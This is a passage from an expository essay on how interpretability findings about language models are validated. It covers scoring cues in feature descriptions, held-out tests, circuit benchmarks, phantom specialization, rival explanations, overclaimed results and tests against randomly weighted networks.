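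Chen also found that delphi gave the model writing each description 10 of the 50 test texts, an ordinary failure to hold out data. Using separate articles, as Delisle and Tan did, would prevent this overlap. But it wouldn't remove the cue provided by the marks, because the software would mark the new texts in the same way.

One of Chen's experiments shows how well such cues carry over to new features and texts. Chen trained a small model on the Neuronpedia texts for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, then tested it on 100 other features. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.53. For a second copy, trained without any descriptions, it was still 0.44. The test features and texts were new to this copy, but the strongest activation was still usually in the middle of the text.

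It is less clear that these cues have misled anyone. The language models scored well below the simple rules. The middle mark pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each model, and the models mostly answered those correctly. Chen couldn't settle whether the number of marks influenced the models. Chen also compared how one commercial model, Jev, scored 49 features on the Neuronpedia texts and on ordinary passages cut at random points. The average score was 0.48 on the Neuronpedia texts and 0.33 on the ordinary passages, though the passages also differed in length and in the share of inactive texts. The two rankings of the features were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test didn't show that the cue had distorted the ranking.

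So a high score on the original items may well reflect a good description, but it can't show this, because someone could get the same score without a description. In Mayo's terms, the test isn't severe. Chen recommends reporting the best score achievable on the same items without descriptions, and checking how the score changes when descriptions are shuffled between features. On the passages cut at random, shuffling reduced Jev's score from 0.33 to 0.01 and that of an openly available Llama model from 0.19 to 0.02. This is better evidence that descriptions carry over to new texts, although a correlation of 0.33 is modest and the result comes from a single-author preprint about one SAE.

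### New cases of the same kind and of a new kind

Delisle and Tan took all their articles, both for writing explanations and for testing them, from Wikipedia. Testing on these articles therefore can't reveal that an explanation relies on something all the texts have in common. Testing on new Mary-and-John sentences made from the old templates has the same limitation.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, measured how much difference it makes to test on new kinds of cases. They studied behaviour rather than features or circuits. Their method tries to describe how a modified language model behaves differently from the original, using prompts grouped by theme into "contexts".

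The two models being compared respond to every prompt. Within each context, the researchers set aside some prompts with all their responses, so that nearly identical responses can't appear in both the set-aside group and the rest. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to the remaining prompts and proposes a difference between the models. A second language model reads this hypothesis and a response to one of the set-aside prompts, without being told which model wrote it, and rates which model the response resembles. The hypothesis passes if these ratings separate the models well enough. The threshold accounts for the number of hypotheses tested and is meant to keep false ones to about 5% of those that pass. The researchers then test the hypothesis on prompts from other contexts.

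They first tested the method on differences they had created by instructing one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses for each persona passed a blind test on held-out prompts, but only about 65% of the contexts produced a hypothesis that identified the persona. The other hypotheses typically described a related but less specific trait. About a third of the hypotheses therefore passed the test despite missing the actual difference.

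They then studied three real modifications: training a Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in a second Llama model, and trying to make a third forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for hypotheses that passed. The last three rows use prompts designed to elicit stereotypes.

| Hypotheses | New prompts, same context | Prompts from other contexts |
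|---|---|---|
| Persona, correctly identified | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Persona, not identified | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Training on reasoning | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Ten edited facts | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Every figure falls in other contexts, and the drop is twice as large for hypotheses that don't identify the persona as for those that do. The second test is therefore somewhat better at telling the two groups apart, though 0.82 is still far above chance.

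Selection probably also explains part of the fall in the last three rows. The first column includes only hypotheses that passed, and they passed because of their scores on those same prompts. Selecting high scores exaggerates them, as with the best of 144 attention heads. This effect could be large for the Harry Potter model, where only about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, but should be tiny for the personas, where nearly every hypothesis passed.

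The choice of prompts mattered even more than the table shows, because the "other contexts" came from the same collection. On a different collection, about values and personality, none of the 135 hypotheses about the Harry Potter model passed. It's reassuring that the test can reject every hypothesis, but someone who used only that collection might have concluded that the modification had no side effects. Tests on the other prompts showed that the model had become more likely to leave answers incomplete or get facts wrong.

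Pope and colleagues claim only that a hypothesis that passes helps a reader tell two models apart on these prompts. They don't claim that every part of it is accurate or that it explains why the models differ. One hypothesis about the model with edited facts was that it tends to describe entertainers as political figures with links to the USSR or Albania. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the researchers suspect that this edit also affected what the model says about other topics. The held-out prompts support the claim about the model's behaviour, but they don't test this suspected cause.

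### Hidden test prompts for circuits

Circuit researchers have started to separate their data in a similar way. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a public test set for developing methods and a private one for ranking them. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or an importance score for each component, and the benchmark measures faithfulness on prompts they haven't seen. This prevents them from tuning a circuit to the test, as long as they can't submit often enough to use the ranking as a guide.

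The benchmark combines the results for all sizes into one number, the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method can't do well just by happening to score highly at one size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches were particularly effective in a competition on the benchmark. One combined several methods, and the other filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. One would expect this if a single search partly fits the quirks of its sample, though there could be other reasons.

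Testing on hidden prompts doesn't show how well a method works outside the benchmark. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB. On the paper's own task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger models in the study, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, an automated search method, recovered 79–99%. The two comparisons used different tasks and measures, so both results could be right. But a researcher who chose EAP-IG for this task because of its MIB ranking would have got poor results.

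### One copying task and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly asked what happens to a circuit when the task stays the same but the inputs change in one respect. In their simple copying task, the model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten more, and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth word. The meaning of the words doesn't matter, so the researchers could replace common words with rare ones without changing the task.

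The researchers sorted words into four bands according to how often they appear in the text used to train the Pythia language models. Rare words also tend to be longer and to have capital letters more often, so they used only lowercase words and matched the bands for length. This left 703 words in each band. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

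For each condition, they drew words and generated 1,500 prompts, using 70% to find the circuit, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. They did this three times, drawing new words each time. With five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

To find each circuit, ACDC patched the connections between components one at a time, using prompts in which random words replaced the repeated ones. It removed a connection if the model's output stayed close enough to the original. The researchers chose the cut-off for "close enough" using only the mixed condition and then applied it to all five conditions, so different cut-offs can't explain why the circuits for rare and common words differ.

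The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were consistently larger. These differences could mean that the models use one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones. Testing each circuit on new prompts from its own band wouldn't show whether they do, because a circuit could do well there whether or not it was specialised.

Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested every circuit on every band. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuit helped across the bands. If they were specific to rare words, they should have done little for common ones. The connections shared by most bands were also enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all the models except the smallest, which was already poor at the task. The researchers could also swap internal activity between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words,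 which suggests that the models represent the relevant information in the same way for both. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation, and call the misleading difference between them "phantom specialization".

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. The researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules, where a cue determined whether the network should copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these networks. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both structure and function. For the main experiment, the researchers calculated an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band if it were about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They could have missed smaller differences, or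 specialisation at particular positions in the text or in features within a component. They also repeated the main comparisons on a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, and found the same pattern.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search had removed. This raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and it hid the differences between the circuits. The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit came from a test that kept whole attention heads, so it is little evidence of whether the proposed connections between the heads are right.

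Changing how common the words are is fairly mild, so the copying result doesn't show that circuits hold up under larger changes. The Mary-and-John circuit, for example, needed extra connections once the sentences repeated both names. Franco and others (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that different templates for the same name task lead to systematically different circuits in three language models. They didn't test each circuit on the other templates, so some of those differences could also be phantoms.

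The researchers also found different circuits when they repeated the search within a single band. These circuits performed the same computation too, so the search seems to pick one of many sets of connections that would work equally well. A circuit can therefore succeed on new prompts of the same kind, and on rarer or more common words, even though repeating the search or changing its settings can select different connections. Success on those prompts supports the claim that the circuit's connections are sufficient for the task, but it gives no reason to prefer them to another set that works equally well.

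## Whether rival explanations fit the same cases

Researchers sometimes publish rival explanations of the same behaviour. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that both seemed credible but gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly correct, and that the two couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

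An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one under consideration that fits the available evidence. Collecting more data may not fix a lack of identifiability. Extra prompts reduce chance variation, which would help someone who had picked the highest-scoring of 144 attention heads when its score was partly luck. But if two explanations predict the same result for every prompt, adding prompts can't distinguish between them.

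### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of ties. One is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the same observations. Take XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it:

$$(A\text{ or }B)\text{ and not }(A\text{ and }B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(A\text{ and not }B)\text{ or }(B\text{ and not }A).$$

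The two formulas agree on all four possible inputs. To find out which one a network uses, a researcher has to look inside it, perhaps for a unit that is active only when both inputs are 1. But internal measurements can also leave more than one explanation open, because many probes or sparse autoencoders may fit the same activity equally well.

The other source is overdetermination, in which several pathways inside the network would each be enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who finds one of these pathways and calls it "the" mechanism is only partly right. GPT-2's backup heads, which can take over from the name movers, are close to an example of overdetermination.

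The paper recommends addressing underspecification by restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by requiring them to be small. It recommends addressing overdetermination by testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The type of intervention affects which heads appear to matter. Suppose a component responds if either of two heads sends it a signal, like an OR gate. Disabling one head changes nothing, so testing each head separately makes both look irrelevant. A search that permanently removes heads one at a time will discard the first and keep the second, so which head ends up in the circuit depends on the order. Disabling both heads and then restoring either one brings the response back, which shows that each is enough on its own. With an AND gate, which needs both signals, disabling either head stops the response, but restoring only one after disabling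 both does not bring it back.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combined removal with restoration in three search methods and tested them on three tasks. The combination produced much more faithful circuits than removal alone for a method that estimates effects with a linear approximation, but made little difference to faithfulness for the other two. So a circuit's faithfulness score may depend very little on whether it includes the alternative pathways. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggested that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but that one that is also complete should be relatively unique. Completeness is a demanding standard, which the 2022 GPT-2 circuit didn't meet.

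### Checking every subcircuit

In a small enough network, a researcher can test every possible circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that takes a number $x$ and passes it to three hidden units. The first two units output $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, while the third always outputs $x$. The network adds the first and third outputs and subtracts the second, so its answer is always $x$.

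There are eight ways to keep some of the hidden units and set the rest to zero:

| Units kept | Output when $x$ is between 0 and 1 | Output when $x$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | $x$ | 0 |
| Second | $-x$ | 0 |
| Third | $x$ | $x$ |
| First and second | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | $2x$ | $x$ |
| Second and third | 0 | $x$ |
| All three | $x$ | $x$ |

The first unit alone reproduces the network perfectly for inputs between 0 and 1, and so does the third. Testing more inputs from that range cannot distinguish the two explanations, but testing a single negative input will show that the third unit is the better one.

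The table also shows that removing any one unit from the complete network flips its output between 0 and 1. A search that removes one unit at a time would therefore stop immediately and return all three, although one would be enough. The paper uses this network to prove that several search algorithms can fail to find a minimal circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched a network trained to compute XOR and found 85 circuits that reproduced the gate perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

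They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and searching the network for activity that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network, so intervening on the network didn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

These numbers probably overstate the variety, because many of the 85 circuits must share most of their parts. XOR is also an unusually weak constraint, since a circuit only has to get four inputs right. A language task rules out far more candidate circuits, but a language model also contains far more of them, and nobody can check them all.

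### 7,561 accounts of the same behaviour

For a language model, a researcher can instead repeat the search with different reasonable settings and see whether the answer changes. Mahale did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) for GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible accounts.

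Mahale preregistered the study and took every setting from a published implementation. A "specification" is a complete set of choices, including the search method, ablation type, success measure, size cut-off and prompt sample. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven search methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the cut-off, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

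A fixed program generated the claims. Each claim placed the behaviour mainly in the early, middle or late layers and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible combinations occurred. The most common, early layers with a distributed circuit, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, late layers with a sparse circuit, came from 28.5%.

To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated a flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

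$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

$N$ is the number of specifications, and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$. Suppose that three of five analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers". There are $5\times4=20$ ways to pick one analyst and then another. In $3\times2=6$ of them both say "early", and in $2\times1=2$ both say "late", so

$$F=1-\frac{6+2}{20}=0.6.$$

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. With nine claims, the rate can't go much above 89%, its value if all nine were equally common.

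The circuits themselves were also very different. For the median pair, 4% of all the connections in either circuit were in both, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about eight. This is still more than chance would produce, since the model has 32,491 connections and two random sets of 200 would overlap by only about 0.3%.

The measure of success affected the flip rate most. When every specification used the same measure, the rate fell to 59.4%. Fixing any other single setting lowered it by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. An analyst who repeated the search on fresh prompts would therefore have removed hardly any of the disagreement, and might have taken the stable result as confirmation.

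Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Mahale removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate was then 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set in advance.

This figure averages over very different cases. If the claim still includes size, the same comparison gives 27.5%, and about 89% of the pairs compared are of two sizes. Circuits of ten connections led to different claims 45% of the time. Circuits of 10,000 connections never did, but this means little, because random sets of 10,000 connections also all led to a single claim.

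Random circuits are a baseline for the other sizes too. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, random ones disagreed 42.3% of the time, while those found by the searches disagreed 27.5% of the time. So the searches detect something about the model, but their results vary too much for an analyst to rely on any one of them.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared.

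It's also unclear how many of these circuits are real rivals, because identifiability concerns explanations that fit equally well. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95, depending on their size. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one, 0.51 is barely better than guessing. Specifications that used comprehensiveness produced 52% of the circuits. This measure usually means how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. Removing a circuit can cause a drop even if the circuit can't do the task by itself. Comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of 3,960 specifications, while the other measures rejected between 63% and 78%.

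Some of the disagreement probably arises because the circuits are answers to different questions, and some because some circuits explain the behaviour badly. Mahale's results are strong evidence that an analyst's choices can determine what a circuit study concludes about this task, but weaker evidence that many good explanations account for the behaviour equally well.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

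Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits for a copying task carried out the same computation, so one could object that Mahale's circuits may also have been different versions of one mechanism.

Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Some of that agreement is luck, because two circuits that are usually right will often be right together. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

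$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Mahale reports a kappa of 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59.7% of prompts. Knowing which prompts one circuit gets right therefore says almost nothing about which prompts another will get right.

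Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, which seems right, but this doesn't show that they use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits hardly do the task, so they may have no mechanism to share. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at every larger size, which is harder to dismiss. However, a circuit that is right 95% of the time makes few errors, and those could come from how each specification disrupts the rest of the model. Two circuits could therefore share a mechanism and still make different errors.

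Both results could also be correct, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but kept the search settings the same, whereas Mahale changed the settings. A better test of the reply would use only circuits that do the task well on their own, and would either swap internal activity between them or test each under the other's settings.

Deciding whether two circuits count as the same mechanism requires a standard. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the related problem of determining whether two models share an interpretation. They note that the field has no precise notion of what makes an interpretation valid. Without one, it is difficult to confirm or refute the claim that different circuits implement the same mechanism.

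### Validation and identification

Researchers often answer doubts about a circuit by citing a high validation score. In a *Position* paper from May 2026, Lin and Liu argue that such a score isn't enough on its own, because "Validation is not identification." A validation score gives the result of a test, and that result shows that one particular mechanism caused the behaviour only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold.

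The GPT-2 circuit scored 87%. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the causal claim. The circuit must include every pathway that contributes to the behaviour, patching must not activate a normally inactive pathway, and the gap between the two names must be a good measure of the behaviour. The score would be the same whether or not patching had activated a normally inactive pathway.

Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's activity along the direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Changing the activity along a perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the first result didn't show that the model relied on the feature's direction.

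Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. If turning up a feature changes the output, the feature has a causal effect, but this doesn't show that the model's activity divides naturally into these features and no others. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three separated them partly, and two, including the study by Makelov and colleagues, separated them clearly. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person rated them, so the audit illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

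Lin and Liu also had two people rate 30 papers. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the raters' disagreements. The raters agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (kappa 0.26). They also saw little more than titles and abstracts, so they could not reliably tell whether the body of a paper contained a particular section.

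Their main argument doesn't depend on these counts. They ask researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Their criticism of the GPT-2 study is a little harsh, because that study searched for removals that its circuit couldn't account for and reported large ones. Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and more elaborate comparisons bring assumptions of their own. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on using counterfactuals to choose between circuits, concedes that its conclusions depend on the causal framework one adopts.

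### Claims that go further than their methods

In a second *Position* paper, published in February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the strength of each claim with the strength of the method behind it, using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest step is association, which is all a probe detects. The next is intervention, such as ablation. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on the same prompt if something inside the model had been different. They also put claims of uniqueness on the highest step.

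By this measure, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods justified. Most of these were one step too high, typically because a paper used patching to find a circuit and then called it "the" circuit. Patching can show that a circuit with certain effects exists, but not that it is the only one.

Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims with human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5, rated all of them independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the strength of the methods, but only 0.56 for the strength of the claims and 0.56 for the gap between claims and methods.

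The models also disagreed about the overall rate, finding excessive claims in 34% to 66% of cases. Opus 4.5 found them in 42% on its second attempt. The models probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature, so even good agreement might reflect shared tendencies. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly to fix the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

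Much depends on how one reads everyday phrases such as "the circuit", which may just mean the one the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that exceeded the methods behind them only because of such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. Their standards also aren't entirely consistent, since the instructions for raters put "encodes" on the highest step, but a checklist for researchers in the same paper puts it on the lowest. They warn that their results concern how readers might interpret the wording and are not evidence that the findings are wrong.

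### What to conclude from a tie

The three philosophical views give different advice when rivals fit equally well. Suppose a researcher thinks the network with three hidden units relies on exactly one of the eight sets of units, and considers each set equally probable. Tests between 0 and 1 eliminate five sets, leaving the first unit alone, the third unit alone, and all three units together. The probability of each remaining set rises from 1/8 to 1/3. The evidence supports the claim that the network relies on the first unit alone, but that claim is still more likely to be false than true.

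Further tests in the same range won't change the odds, because all three sets lead to the same predictions. Anyone who believes that explaining well is a way of confirming can appeal to simplicity, which favours a single unit over all three but doesn't distinguish the first unit from the third. Simplicity can also mislead, as it would have for GPT-2 by favouring the circuit without backup heads. On Harman's account, a researcher who can't reject the rivals shouldn't infer any one of them.

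Predictivists recommend fresh evidence, but a new number between 0 and 1 can't help the researcher choose between the accounts, because they give the same answer there. Strict predictivism also has an odd consequence. If one researcher used the data to arrive at the first unit and a colleague had guessed the third in advance, the data would support the colleague's account more, even though both accounts fit the data perfectly. Weak predictivists can avoid this, because anyone can calculate that both accounts are exactly right throughout the range, so neither needs a successful prediction to show that it isn't overfitted. The researcher needs a case on which the rivals disagree, whether or not it is new.

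Mayo's account explains why. If the network relied on the third unit, the claim about the first would be false but would still pass every test between 0 and 1, so those tests have no severity for that claim. They severely test the broader claim that the network relies on one of the three remaining sets, because the other five would have failed. This supports the advice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to report the whole class of explanations that fit. A Bayesian can accept that advice too, since the broader claim has a probability of 1.

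All this assumes that only one of the rivals is right. If two pathways would each produce the behaviour, the researcher should report both.

Whether we need to choose between explanations that fit equally well also depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that allows good enough prediction or control. They also consider stricter criteria for those who want a unique explanation, and using several complementary tests. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires less precise knowledge of a model's internal variables than editing a single piece of knowledge. An engineer who only needs to predict the three-unit network's output between 0 and 1 can safely use the first unit as the explanation. But if the engineer then removes the other two units to save computation, the network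 will output 0 for every negative number.

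## Whether one case can explain the model and vouch for the method

When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers often accept the one that came from a method they trust. A common reason for trusting a method is that it has given good explanations before. This reasoning is circular if they accept a finding because of the method and then count the same finding, because it seems right, as evidence that the method is sound.

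The GPT-2 study risked circular reasoning because path patching was new when Wang and colleagues used it. The sensible explanation involving name movers made the method look good, and the method was part of the reason to believe the explanation. The researchers also had some evidence that avoided this circularity, such as their correct prediction that repeating both names would cause errors. Many studies rely more heavily on whether the result looks right.

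### Checking against experts and published circuits

The *Position* paper that provides a checklist for explainability research also reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, who each described a recent project. To judge their explanations, 15 (44.1%) compared them with expert knowledge, 13 used sanity checks, 12 used quantitative measures and four ran user studies. Respondents could give more than one answer. Eight either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

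The sample is small, but taken together the answers are slightly worrying. Fifteen people said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. Only ten had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, while 18 had chosen it because it was easy to implement or well documented.

Expert knowledge is about the task, but a model may do the task differently from an expert. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. One attribution method produces a map that highlights the lungs, and another produces a map that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A radiologist will prefer the first map. But if pneumonia was more common at that hospital, the model may have learned to rely on the label, in which case the second map is right. Judging methods by expert knowledge penalises them for revealing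 the kind of fault that people hope to find.

Circuit researchers often compare new methods with published circuits instead. The automated search that picked out nine heads, all among the 26 in the GPT-2 circuit, is an early example. More recently, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that finds circuits in GPT-2 small. The program removes connections a few at a time and is rewarded for making the circuit smaller while keeping its predictions close to the full model's. Khadka trained it on twelve tasks, then applied it to seven new ones.

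Earlier studies had identified 44 attention heads as responsible for six of the new tasks, and the program's circuits contained 42 of them. Khadka argues that because people found those heads without using the program's reward, recovering them "shows the circuit captures the real mechanism".

This answers the reasonable worry that the program might be rewarded for circuits unrelated to how the model works. But circuit studies generally use patching to search for circuits, and the program's reward also comes from patching. As with the earlier automated search, the match may mainly show that two uses of patching agree.

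The count of recovered heads also doesn't penalise a circuit for including too many heads. A circuit with all 144 heads would recover every published head. The program's circuits for the new tasks had between 480 and 1,175 connections, which could involve many heads. A circuit of 100 randomly chosen heads would contain all seven heads named for one of the tasks about 7% of the time.

Two of Khadka's other checks don't use published circuits. Removing the program's circuit from the full model left almost none of the behaviour, and random sets of the same number of connections couldn't reproduce the behaviour. These checks are better evidence that the chosen connections matter, though they still depend on patching.

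### How much a single report can show

An invented example shows how much one case can establish. A researcher uses a method to test whether a trained network contains a certain mechanism. If the method is reliable, it gives a positive result with probability 0.9 when the mechanism is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If the method is unreliable, it gives a positive result with probability 0.8 in both situations, perhaps because it produces a tidy explanation of almost anything.

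The researcher thinks the method is as likely to be reliable as not. The mechanism is the one an expert would expect, so the researcher gives it a 0.8 probability of being present. Whether the mechanism is present does not depend on whether the method is reliable.

The method reports the mechanism. Let $R$ mean that the method is reliable, $M$ that the mechanism is present, and $+$ that the method reports it. The chance of this report from a reliable method is

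$$P(+\mid R)=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,$$

compared with 0.8 from an unreliable one. So

$$P(R\mid +)=\frac{0.5\times0.74}{0.5\times0.74+0.5\times0.8}=\frac{0.37}{0.77}\approx0.48.$$

To update the probability of the mechanism, the researcher needs the chance of a report when it is present and when it is absent, averaged over the two kinds of method:

$$P(+\mid M)=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85,$$

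$$P(+\mid \text{not-}M)=0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.8=0.45,$$

$$P(M\mid +)=\frac{0.8\times0.85}{0.8\times0.85+0.2\times0.45}=\frac{0.68}{0.77}\approx0.88.$$

In this example, the report makes the mechanism more credible, because the method might be reliable. But it makes the method slightly less credible, because an unreliable method was a bit more likely than a reliable one to give the expected answer.

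The researcher might go round the circle anyway. The mechanism now seems to be there, so the method must have got it right. Even if the researcher treats the mechanism as certain, the probability that the method is reliable only rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8}\approx0.53.$$

Suppose the researcher reads the same report again, starting from 0.53 for the method and 0.88 for the mechanism. The same calculation raises the mechanism's probability to about 0.94, even though the researcher has learned nothing new and has only counted one report twice.

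A better test is to run the method on a null network, which is a network known to lack the mechanism. A reliable method reports nothing with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one with probability 0.2. If it reports nothing,

$$P(R\mid \text{no report})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx0.82.$$

If the researcher does this first and the method then reports the mechanism in the trained network, the mechanism's probability rises to 0.94. The circular reasoning gave the same figure, but here two separate observations support it. If the method had reported the mechanism in the null network, the probability that the method was reliable would have fallen to 0.11.

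The result depends on how the unreliable method goes wrong. If it reported this mechanism only 20% of the time, the original report would have raised the probability that the method is reliable from 0.5 to 0.79. So agreement with expectations can be good evidence for a method, as long as a bad method would rarely have agreed. This is Mayo's idea of severity applied to the method. An attribution map that highlights somewhere in the lungs on a chest X-ray is weak evidence for the method that produced it, because lungs fill most of the picture. A map that picks out a small patch a radiologist had privately marked is stronger evidence, at least if the model uses that patch.

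### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time found voxels whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analyses did not correct for the number of voxels tested. Picking the best of 144 attention heads without accounting for how many were tested is the same mistake.

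*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activity over each sentence. Some components of that activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Probes also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing.

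The paper points out that the correlations are an easy case, because correcting for the number of comparisons would remove them. The probe results are harder to dismiss, because a random network scrambles a sentence without erasing it. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" probably leave different traces, which a probe can learn to tell apart. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that training taught the network to work out sentiment.

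To avoid that mistake, the paper proposes running the same method on many random copies of the network. If $k$ of $B$ copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If four of 100 copies match the trained network, this gives 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

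The researchers used 100 random copies in each of three experiments. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed a trend toward beating the copies, so a larger study might find a significant difference. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

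In the third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model gave clearly better predictions than the random copies.

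The choice of null network therefore depends on the claim. Keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers add something, which is a stricter test of those layers than using a fully random network. With fully random copies, someone might credit the later layers with geographical information that was already in the embeddings.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

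For the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were often close. The researchers also ran a control in which every token entered the network as fresh noise, so that the same word looked different each time, and its scores were near chance. This suggests that the high scores for random networks didn't come only from cues in the marks, like those Chen found, assuming the software marked all the texts in the same way.

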